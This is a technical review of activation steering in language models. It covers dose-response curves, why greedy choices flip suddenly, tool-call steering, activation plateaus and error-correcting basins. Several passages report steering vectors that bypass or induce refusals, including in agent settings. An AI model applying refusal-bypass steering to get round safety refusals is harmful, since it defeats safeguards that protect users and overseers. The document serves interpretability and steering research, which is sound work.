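In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B acting as an agent that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The model is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Yap made vectors for five traits and tested each on 50 scenarios per setting. The table gives the average number of "proactive" tool calls, meaning any except asking the user, and the share of scenarios in which the model called no tool.

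| Coefficient | Autonomy: proactive calls | Autonomy: no calls | Tool-use eagerness: proactive calls | Tool-use eagerness: no calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 22% | 0.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 30% | 1.48 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.92 | 36% | 4.00 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Yap distinguishes three shapes for the curve of effect against coefficient. For autonomy, the effect rises smoothly and then drops sharply between coefficients of 3 and 5. The effect of the deference vector follows the same pattern, but collapses by a coefficient of 3 when Yap applies the vector to every token.

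The vector for tool-use eagerness produces what Yap calls a phase transition. At coefficients of 1 and 2, the model more often called no tool at all. At 3, it switched to mostly searching the web, which made up 88% of its tool calls. The average number of proactive calls grew at every step, so the jump shows in the share of scenarios without calls and in the kind of call the model made.

In the third shape, the push mostly just suppresses a behavior. Vectors for persistence and risk calibration made the model ask the user less often without leading it to do much else instead.

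The choice of measure can also change how the effect appears to grow. On one of Yap's measures, a scenario counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user. With the autonomy vector at a coefficient of 5, the model made no calls of any kind, so it would get a perfect score on this measure even though it had collapsed. The persistence and risk vectors also had their largest effects on this measure, mainly because they stopped the model from asking.

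All three shapes come from one model, tested at no more than five non-zero coefficients per trait, so the exact position of a cliff or jump is uncertain. The amplitude is also hard to interpret. Yap reports that the tool-use push at a coefficient of 3 was 12.8 times the stream's "RMS norm". η was about 0.28 if that means the root-mean-square size of the stream's 2,048 entries, or 12.8 if it means the stream's full length.

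### Potency and maximum effect

Researchers often reduce a dose-response curve to one number. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a measure from earlier work that defines steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the effects at different coefficients. If the response is curved, the slope depends on the range of coefficients tested. In the three-token example, the joy words gain 60 percentage points between coefficients of 0 and 1, 28.5 between 1 and 2, and 1.5 between 2 and 3.

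A similar problem arises when an experimenter calibrates a vector in chat and then uses it in an agent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) examines the usual summary of transfer, which is the effect in the agent divided by the effect in chat at the same coefficient. A ratio below 1 could mean that the vector needs a larger coefficient to produce the same effect in the agent (lower potency), or that the largest effect it can produce there is smaller (lower efficacy). Pinto borrows both terms from pharmacology.

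Suppose the effect in chat follows a sigmoid curve that reaches half its maximum at a coefficient of 5. In one agent, the maximum is the same but the midpoint moves to 6. In another, the midpoint stays at 5 but the maximum falls to 44% of the chat maximum. At a coefficient of 4, both agents show 0.44 times the chat effect. At 8, the first agent shows 0.92 times the chat effect, while the second still shows 0.44. A larger coefficient would therefore bring the effect close to its chat level in the first agent but not in the second, and this difference would be missed if the effect were measured only at 4.

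Pinto measured full curves in both settings for vectors that induce or bypass refusals. Each model's midpoints are in its own units, so only their ratio can be compared between rows.

| Model and behaviour | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint in agent | Agent ÷ chat | Range of the effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | 0.07 to 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | 0.91 to 2.01 |
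| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 | 0.59 to 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | 0.84 to 10.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 | 0.87 to 2.61 |

In all five cases, the effect ratio was below 1 at some coefficients and above 1 at others, so the same vector could appear stronger or weaker in the agent depending on the coefficient. Llama needed a larger push in the agent, while Qwen2.5-7B needed a smaller one. Yet at high coefficients their effect ratios for inducing refusal were nearly the same, at 1.00 and 1.04, because little difference remains to measure near the top of both curves.

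A pure sideways shift would move the ratio towards 1 but not past it, so the curves must differ in other ways too. Pinto's tests reject a pure shift in three of the five cases. The fitted maximum effects agreed to within about 0.01, but this is weak evidence of equal efficacy because, for example, when a vector bypasses refusals, the effect stops growing once no refusals remain, however strong the vector is. The evidence that midpoints can move in either direction is also limited. Only Llama's midpoint clearly moved upwards, and its interval included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high coefficients.

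Differences in the length of the residual stream explain much of the variation in midpoints between models. With Gemma-3-12B included, chat midpoints differed by a factor of 479 in raw coefficients and by a factor of 22 after Pinto divided them by the stream's length. Without Gemma, the divided midpoints differed by a factor of 2.7. But length doesn't explain the shift from chat to agents. The stream was shorter in the agent in all five cases in the table, which would predict a lower midpoint every time.

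Pinto excluded one case from these conclusions because the output became incoherent. When a vector induced refusals in OLMo-2-7B running as an agent, the measured effect reached 0.995 at a coefficient of 30 but fell to about zero at 43, where only 1% of outputs were coherent. A sigmoid fitted to these points had its midpoint at 37, where the effect was already falling. This made it appear that the agent needed a push about 20 units larger than in chat, although the observed curve first crossed one half at a coefficient 3.6 units lower than in chat.

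## Why does a steered choice flip at one point instead of shifting gradually?

For a single decision under greedy decoding, the model makes one choice at every coefficient up to some value and a different choice beyond it. The flip point is the smallest coefficient at which the choice changes to the target.

In the best-measured case, the model's internal state changes steadily as the added vector gets stronger, and the jump appears only when the model selects a single token. A sudden flip therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network has an internal threshold below which the vector has no effect.

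### Switching one tool for another

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, steered 12 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt lists some tools and ends with a request, such as "What is the weather in Tokyo?" The model replies with the name of a tool and the arguments to pass to it.

The steering vector is a difference of means. For each tool, the researchers average the residual stream at the last prompt token over two or three requests that clearly call for that tool. They then subtract the average for the tool the request calls for (the source) from the average for the tool they want the model to choose (the target). They multiply this difference by a coefficient and add it only at the last prompt token, just before the model picks its first output token. A coefficient of 1 covers the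 full distance between the two averages.

Steering from the weather tool to the search tool changed the arguments as well as the name, so the location "Tokyo" became the search query "weather in Tokyo". The model continues from whatever name it has just written, so changing one token is enough to change the whole call. When Wu and colleagues wrote the target tool's name into the prompt instead of steering, the arguments had the right form about as often as they did with steering. The rate was 70% with either method on Gemma 3 4B, and on Qwen 3 4B it was 27% with the name in the prompt and 23% with steering.

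A list of 15 tools gives 210 ordered pairs of source and target. With α at 0.7, steering produced the target's full name for 119 pairs on Gemma 3 4B, 150 on Qwen 3 4B and 125 on Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length, used as a control, did so for one or two pairs per model. Even those few may not be caused by the added vectors, since the unsteered models already named the target for up to three pairs.

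Many of the failures occur because four of the tools' names begin with "get", and a push that affects only the first token can't determine which of the four follows. If we count only the first token, the success rates at this setting are 81% to 88%.

To follow single decisions, the researchers raised α from 0 to 1 and compared the stream with the tool vectors by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors). Similarity to the source and the target changed almost linearly, while similarity to other tools hardly changed. The predicted call stayed the same until α reached about 0.6, then changed in one step.

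### The strength sweep

Wu and colleagues also measured success at a range of coefficients, with 20 pairs of tools at each. These are the results for the eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters:

| Model | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 | Estimated 50% crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 20% | 95% | 100% | 0.58 |
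| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0% | 20% | 85% | 100% | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0% | 35% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 35% | 85% | 100% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0.53 |

All eight models were still at 100% with coefficients of 2 and 3, though most of the smaller models needed a larger coefficient to reach 100%. The crossings are estimates based on straight lines between neighbouring points on a coarse grid. Gemma 3 4B went from 0% to 95% between coefficients of 0.5 and 0.7, so its true crossing could be almost anywhere in that interval.

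In seven of the eight models, between a fifth and a half of the pairs had switched by 0.5. On Qwen 3 4B, 4 of the 20 pairs had switched by 0.5, another 13 by 0.7, and the last 3 by 1.0. An early version of the paper described a phase transition at 0.6 to 0.7, but the table doesn't support its claim that steering does nothing below that range.

A stricter test required the full name and included only requests that were not used to make the vectors. In the same eight models, the success rate ranged from 83% to 98% at 0.7 and from 92% to 100% at 1.0.

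### How a steady change produces a sudden flip

The logit margin is the target's logit minus its rival's. If we leave aside the final normalisation for a moment, the logits depend linearly on the final stream, so a push at the last layer changes the margin in a straight line:

margin = m₀ + αs

Here m₀ is the margin without steering, and s is how much the whole steering vector raises the target's logit relative to the rival's. The greedy choice flips where the margin crosses zero, at α = −m₀/s.

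Suppose the margin is −3 + 4α, and that only these two tokens are in the running:

| α | Margin | Probability of the target | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 5% | rival |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 27% | rival |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 45% | rival |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 55% | target |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% | target |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 95% | target |

The target token's probability rises steadily around the flip, by 10 percentage points between α = 0.7 and 0.8 and by a similar amount in the steps on either side. The choice flips at α = 0.75 because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and that is where the target overtakes the original choice.

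Sampling can also produce a nearly abrupt flip. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the margins in the example become ten times larger, and the target's probability jumps from 12% at α = 0.7 to 88% at α = 0.8.

Normalisation doesn't move the flip point. In these models, the final normalisation divides the whole stream by one positive number and then applies fixed weights to its entries. Because the added vector also changes the stream's magnitude, the division can make the margin change unevenly as steering gets stronger, but it can't turn a negative margin into a positive one.

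With more than two candidates, the target must be more probable than every other candidate to be chosen, and the greedy choice can flip more than once. In the three-token example based on the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, greedy decoding would switch from "sad" to "happy" at a coefficient of 0.82 and from "happy" to "ecstatic" at 1.72.

### Is the margin really a straight line?

Researchers often assume so. For instance, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* fits its straight line to the average logit margin. The tool-calling study allows a more direct check.

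Wu and colleagues took pairs of requests that call different tools and recorded the difference between their residual streams. They split this difference into the part along the steering direction and the remainder. They added the whole difference, or one of its parts, to the first request's stream and measured how much of the gap in logits between the two requests each addition closed. If the margin responds linearly, the two parts' effects should add up to the effect of the whole.

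At the last layer, the whole difference closed 100% of the gap, and the two parts' separate effects added up to between 96% and 101% in the five models tested. Earlier in the network, the sum can fall short of the whole. After the 21st of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, the parts closed 35% and 20% of the gap separately, or 55% in total, while the whole closed 76%. The larger push had a more than proportional effect there, which would be expected if later layers absorb part of a small push.

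A separate experiment gives a rough estimate of the starting margins. It added a constant to the logit of the target tool's first token, without changing the residual stream. Greedy decoding switches to that token once the constant exceeds the margin by which it trails the leading token, so the share of choices that flip is the share of margins smaller than the constant.

| Constant added to the logit | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
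|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| 20 | 23% | 67% | 67% |

Some of these failures must have another cause, because tools that share a first token can still end up with the wrong name. But names can't explain most of the failures, because activation steering reached 80% on Gemma and 93% on Qwen with the same pairs and scoring. Typical deficits were therefore well above 10, and often above 20 on Gemma.

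With margins this large, even the probabilities change almost all at once. If the margin rises linearly from −20 at α = 0 to +20 at α = 1, the target's probability is 2% at α = 0.4 and 98% at α = 0.6. Sampled replies would therefore switch almost as abruptly as greedy ones.

### Why the flip comes near the halfway point

A flip at 0.5 or 0.6 can be evidence that the model resists smaller pushes only if layers after the steered one could absorb them. The table for the strength sweep doesn't list the layer, but the study's main steering runs add the vector at the last layer, so the sweep very probably did too, which would leave no later layer to absorb the push.

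Suppose a request's stream starts at the source tool's average state. Adding half the difference between the two averages puts it exactly midway between them. If the margin is −A at the source's average and +B at the target's, a straight line between them crosses zero at

α = A / (A + B)

The crossing point is 0.5 when the model is equally sure of its choice in both states. The highest crossing in the sweep, 0.61, requires A to be about 1.6 times B, an unremarkable difference, so simple arithmetic explains where the flip occurs. As expected, steering almost always succeeds at a coefficient of 1, because the added vector has by then moved the residual stream close to a state in which the model would call the target tool anyway.

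Steering at a middle layer flipped somewhat fewer choices than steering at the last layer with the same coefficient, α. In a test with five tools, steering 58% to 71% of the way through three models succeeded 70% to 78% of the time at α = 0.7, compared with 83% to 92% at the last layer. At α = 1 the gap nearly closed, with 95% to 100% success at the middle layers and 97% to 100% at the last. The flip point may therefore be a little higher when later layers can alter the effect of the added vector, but two coefficients are too few to show by how much.

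### Sharp flips, smooth averages

Requests have different unsteered margins, so they flip at different points. Wu and colleagues found that the request "Calculate 15 * 37" resisted steering away from the calculator, which they attribute to how strongly it specifies the tool. Its unsteered margin is presumably very negative.

Suppose the slope is 4 on every prompt, and the starting margins follow a bell curve with an average of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. The share of prompts that have flipped rises from 16% at α = 0.5 to 50% at 0.75 and 84% at 1.0. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the share rises from 16% to 84% between α = 0.7 and 0.8. So with greedy decoding, the steepness of an average curve reflects how similar the prompts are and can't be used to tell how abruptly the choice changes on any one prompt.

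The tool-calling curves are steep partly because the study scales each push to the distance between the two tools in a pair, so a coefficient of 0.5 means half that distance. If the study had used the same push length for every pair, tools that are close together would probably have flipped with a shorter push than tools that are far apart, and the average would have risen more gradually.

Slopes also differ between prompts and can be negative. If a prompt has a negative slope and starts on the rival's side, no positive coefficient can flip the choice, because a stronger push moves it further from the target. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found many datasets in which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), the share was 29% to 43%, depending on the kind of prompt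 used to make the vector, although the average margin rose for every kind.

Part of the cause is that a vector can also encode a preference for an answer letter. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reports that steering towards a behaviour worked better on one dataset when its answer was labelled A, and on another when it was labelled B. If each unit of steering adds 1 to the target answer's margin through the behaviour and 2 to A's margin through a preference for that letter, the slope is 3 when the target answer is A and −1 when it is B. With the labels split evenly, the average slope is positive, at 1, even though half of the prompts move in the wrong direction.

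Steering also depends on how well the vector matches the prompt. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that many combinations with low cosine similarity failed to shift the margin in the intended direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested 36 sets of two-option questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering direction.

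The tool-calling study has a similar result. On 995 requests from the MetaTool benchmark, the choice switched 47% to 57% of the time for the third of tool pairs with the most similar vectors, compared with 67% to 84% for the least similar third. When two tools' average states are close, variation between requests is large relative to the distance between those states, so flip points should spread out more.

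### A margin that hardly moved under small pushes

In all of these examples, a small push moves the margin slightly even when the choice stays the same. Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, report a case where a small push didn't seem to move the margin at all.

The experiment used Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned model with 42 layers. The prompt instructs the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 for that many points, and to maximise its points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 brings a feeling of pain, and others that choosing 2 brings pleasure. In a preliminary test, the model chose 3 in all 50 trials when the prompt mentioned neither, but in only 2 of 900 trials when the prompt linked 3 to pain.

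Bianco and Shiller steered the model with a difference-of-means vector (pleasure minus pain), rescaled to length 1. They added it at the last prompt token, after the 16th layer, at 19 strengths from −200 to 200. The margin is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3". To check their set-up, they repeated the sweep with a direction taken from the model's output weights, which should directly raise the logit for "2" relative to "3".

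| Push | Margin, pleasure-minus-pain direction | Margin, output direction |
|---|---|---|
| −200 | −0.31 | −57.94 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| +200 | 2.19 | 51.06 |
| Change per unit, between −2 and 2 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

If we count only "2" and "3", the strongest positive push raised the probability of "2" from 78% to 90%, and the strongest negative push lowered it to 42%, making "3" the more likely of the two.

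Bianco and Shiller offer two explanations for the flat stretch around zero. The vector may point mostly in directions that don't affect the decision, or the later layers may be robust to small pushes. The first would produce a shallow straight line, and the second a flat stretch followed by a rise. The second curve is inconsistent with the straight-line account of flips because its slope changes.

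The measurements near zero can't distinguish the two. A straight line through the results at 0 and +200 rises by 0.0047 per unit, so a push of 2 would add about 0.01 to the margin. But the reported margins are all multiples of 1/32, or about 0.03, so a change of 0.01 could disappear in rounding. The slopes given for steering at other layers don't help either, since they are just the shift at +200 divided by 200. Intermediate pushes would be more informative. On a straight line, a push of 50 would add about 0.23, enough to see. The researchers tested that strength, but their tables give margins only for 0 and ±200.

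Comparing the two ends of the range gives better evidence that the response isn't a straight line. If it were, opposite pushes would have equal and opposite effects. When Bianco and Shiller steered after the 11th layer, a push of +200 raised the margin by only 0.13, while −200 lowered it by 1.50. When they steered after the 14th layer, the effects were reversed, with the push towards pleasure lowering the margin by 0.69 and the opposite push raising it by 0.56. The layers after the steering point therefore bend the response or reverse it.

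This still doesn't show that small pushes have no effect. An amplitude of 200 may take the model far outside its normal states, and the study doesn't report the length of the residual stream vectors, so the amplitude can't be converted to a relative one. The evidence also comes from one model and one template. One analysis lists 38 measurements over the 19 strengths, which suggests that each point is based on only two prompts.

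## What inside the network absorbs small pushes?

When an experimenter steers before the last layer, the remaining layers process the altered residual stream, and their updates can cancel part of the push. Activations from ordinary text are also often surrounded by an activation plateau, a region in which small changes hardly alter the output. The cancelling happens within a single pass through the network, unlike self-correction, in which a model corrects a mistake in text it has already generated.

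### Plateaus around real activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated an activation vector in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model, and found that the next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. The vector was the last token's residual stream after the first layer, taken from runs on ten-token snippets of web text. They rotated it in random directions, keeping its length constant, and measured the change in probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

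An added vector perpendicular to the stream would need a relative amplitude (η) of 0.84 to turn the stream that far. The unscaled difference-of-means vectors that Wu, Zhao and Chen measured in Qwen3 have an η of 0.12 to 0.27, enough to turn it 7° to 15°. The comparison is rough because the model, layer and kind of direction all differ, but a typical steering vector could easily be too short to leave a plateau of this size.

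For comparison, Heimersheim and Mendel started from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones. With these, the output began to change as soon as the rotation started.

The experiment tested a prediction about superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature leaks a little into the others. A network that computes with such features has to remove this leakage to keep it from building up from layer to layer. If it does, a small disturbance spread over many features should disappear, while one of the same size concentrated in a few features should be more likely to get through.

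Pushes towards another text's activation ended the plateau at a smaller amplitude than pushes towards a random point. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on 1,000 prompts in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. The final state changed fastest at a push of about 21 towards another text's activation and about 26 towards a random point. The residual stream vector had a typical length of 56, so the relative amplitudes were about 0.37 and 0.47.

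Heimersheim later became less confident in this second result because of a problem with the baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that a direction changes the output more when it partly subtracts the original activation.

### Moving from one text to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line between the activations of two prompts, A and B. They replaced the last token's stream after the first layer with

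A + t(B − A)

and raised t from 0 to 1 in small steps. This is the same as steering prompt A with the vector B − A at a growing coefficient.

Janiak and colleagues gradually shifted an activation in Qwen2-0.5B from its value for "The house at the end of the street was very" to its value for "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's final state stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. They call the stretches where the final state barely changes stable regions, and suggest that prompts with similar meanings share one.

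Here the final state jumps, whereas in the tool-calling study the internal state changed steadily and only the greedy choice jumped. The logit margin between the two prompts' top predictions follows a curve similar to the final state's, so a plateau could explain why the margin hardly moved under small pushes in the pain–pleasure study.

Stable regions develop during training. In OLMo models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight, and they steepened as training went on. The 1B model's curves stopped steepening earlier than the 7B model's. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the steepest part of the curve was also steeper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models, so by this measure smaller models have more gradual thresholds. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

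### How layers build a plateau

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, used the same kind of interpolation in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. Each successive layer made the flat parts flatter and the boundary sharper. Early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones when the number of layers between the change and the measurement was held constant.

In a toy model, let x be the position between two texts, with 0 at text A and 1 at text B, and suppose each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³. This rule pulls points towards the nearer end.

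| Starting position | After 2 layers | After 4 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After six layers, a push of 0.45 has almost vanished, while a push of 0.55 has moved the state nearly all the way to B, even though no single layer has a sharp threshold.

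In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus come from the feedforward step, the part of each layer that processes each token on its own. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the output of this step constant along the whole path, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the output of attention constant made little difference. The plateaus also remained in a version of the model without normalisation.

Depth may explain part of the effect of model size that Janiak and colleagues found, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. But it can't explain a difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which both have 28 layers.

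### Which directions break the plateau sooner

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid the earlier baseline problem by removing the part of each direction that lies along the original activation. They rotate an activation a by an angle θ towards a perpendicular direction d of length 1:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d

They do this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, measure how far the state at the second-to-last layer moves, and take the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold.

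Their main test compares pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. If the model responded only to the overall size of a push, after allowing for how sensitive it is to each direction, a mixture would break the plateau as easily as a pure direction. If it responds specially to the pure directions, a mixture has to go further. They fit the breaking points with

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

where x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions, and x₁ and y₁ are the pushes that break the plateau when each direction acts alone. An exponent p of 2 means that the pure directions have no advantage. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be longer than a pure push by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). The last column of the table applies this formula to the median p.

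| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Mean difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
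| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The concepts include natural languages, programming languages and verb tense. MELBO searches without labelled examples for directions that have a large effect on later layers. Principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

The advantage over mixtures is consistent but small, around 5% for the best directions, and the advantage over random directions can be larger. In a toy network with known features, a push broke the plateau at a length of 4.1 to 4.3 along a feature, 4.70 along an even mixture of two features, and 5.93 along a random direction.

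The true advantage in language models may be larger than the table shows, because a difference of means only approximates the direction the model uses. In the toy network, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true features but only 2.3 to 2.6 along test directions that had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with them. Difference-of-means directions also gave a mean p above 2 in five other models, and at layers 5, 10 and 20. Gemma-2-9B has clear plateaus, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues noted for Gemma doesn't hold for every model and method.

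### Circles through an activation

In October 2026, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space between plateaus. They draw a circle around the origin that passes through an activation, so that every point on it has the same length. They send the points through one or more layers and record two quantities:

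- Norm growth is a point's length after the layers divided by its length before.
- Speed is how far the output moves for a small step along the circle. Low speed means that the layers pack neighbouring points together, and high speed means that they spread them apart.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations grew moderately. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance grew less, and at many layers they shrank. An activation can shrink only if the layer's update points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

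At the best layer of each model, a simple cut-off on norm growth separated natural from artificial activations with an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama, 0.997 for OLMo and 0.965 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Near the end of the network, the same test was close to chance for Llama (0.555) and Qwen (0.478).

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the network moves the activations towards more natural states.

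The researchers could distinguish natural from artificial activations by drawing a circle through two activations and following it through several layers. Speed at a single layer doesn't distinguish them. Two natural activations usually lie in separate regions of low speed, with a region of high speed between them that the paper calls a velocity barrier, while two artificial ones usually share a low-speed region. The height of the barrier separated the two kinds with scores of 0.938 to 0.996.

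The valleys are the "basins" in the paper's title. In the toy calculation above, the two basins are the ranges below and above 0.5, and the barrier is at 0.5, where nearby points move apart.

### Steering from one basin to another

If plateaus are basins, a steering vector should work when it carries the activation over a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues looked for basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. At many tokens they found two, one containing the activations of compliant answers and the other those of refusals. When they asked the model "Why is the sky blue?" and pushed only the activation of the answer's first token into the refusal basin, the model refused, and the activations of the following tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin. They illustrate this with a handful of maps and don't give a success rate.

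The language experiment is larger. English, Chinese and Greek text each had its own basin in the middle layers of Llama, and the English one was the widest. To steer English text towards Chinese, the researchers used a difference-of-means vector and chose the coefficient separately for each token:

1. Trace a circle from the token's activation in the steering direction and measure the speed along it.
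2. Find the valley that contains the activation.
3. Choose the coefficient that lands the activation at the deepest speed minimum beyond that valley, up to a maximum strength.
4. If the only other minimum lies in the opposite direction, leave the token alone, since the output is often Chinese already.
5. If there is no other minimum, use a fixed coefficient tuned in advance. This happened for less than 0.5% of tokens.

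The table shows how often the most probable next token was Chinese and how often it was from another language, with 10,000 starting tokens from each source. The rest are tokens that could belong to any language, such as punctuation.

| Coefficient | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: not Chinese | Other web text: Chinese | Other web text: not Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
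| Tuned, same for all tokens | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Basin rule | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token, in hindsight | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's headline result, on web text outside Wikipedia, is 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than with the tuned coefficient. These relative changes equal 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. The basin rule closed about 40% of the gap to the best possible coefficients on this text, but only 9% on Wikipedia, where the tuning text came from.

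Finlayson and colleagues conclude that basins play an active role in the model's computation. The gain shows that speed minima carry information about how far to push. But they don't compare their method with another rule that adapts to each token, such as the fixed target angle that Aparin and Gaintseva use, so some of the gain may come from adapting the coefficient at all. The result also covers only a single next token, and longer text would test fluency as well.

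### How later layers counteract a push

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's update pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers scaled up one layer's update, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly, up to double the update's normal size.

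In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancelled some components of the previous layer's update almost completely but enlarged others by about half. A push of 10 would therefore nearly vanish in some directions and grow to about 15 in others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer doesn't oppose.

Layers that oppose a push produce a threshold only if they remove a smaller share of a large push than of a small one. If each of ten layers removed 30% of whatever push reached it, 2.8% of any push would remain, large or small, and a plot of response against push size would be a shallow straight line.

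There is some evidence that they do. Patrawala and colleagues report that the opposition begins to weaken once the previous update is more than twice its normal size. They suggest this may be why steering with sparse autoencoder directions takes such large coefficients, though they didn't test it by steering. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found a similar pattern in diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole text over many steps. The final layers removed most of the change caused by a push at layer 6 along a direction that tracks progress through those steps, but pushes towards extreme values left a lasting difference.

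This opposition can't be the only source of plateaus, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel first saw plateaus. Not all disturbances shrink, either. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026), a study of how to delete weights from a model, injected errors as large as those the deletion causes. Most shrank as they passed through the network, but errors injected at some layers grew.

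### What the account predicts about the choice of layer

If each layer absorbs part of a push, steering at an earlier layer should take a larger relative amplitude and produce a sharper flip. The tool-calling results fit the prediction about amplitude, since the same coefficient flipped fewer choices at a middle layer than at the last layer. The interpolation experiments fit the prediction about sharpness. In GPT-2 Large, changes at earlier layers gave flatter plateaus and sharper boundaries, and in Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother jump after the seventh layer than after the first.

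Adding a vector later in the network doesn't always strengthen its effect, even though fewer layers remain to absorb it. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of 48. The layers that follow also turn a change of topic into suitable words.

An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows both effects. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept vector to one of ten sentences in the prompt and asked the model which sentence they had altered. With a push of length 5 at layer 2, the model was right 88% of the time. When the push was applied at layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance (10%).

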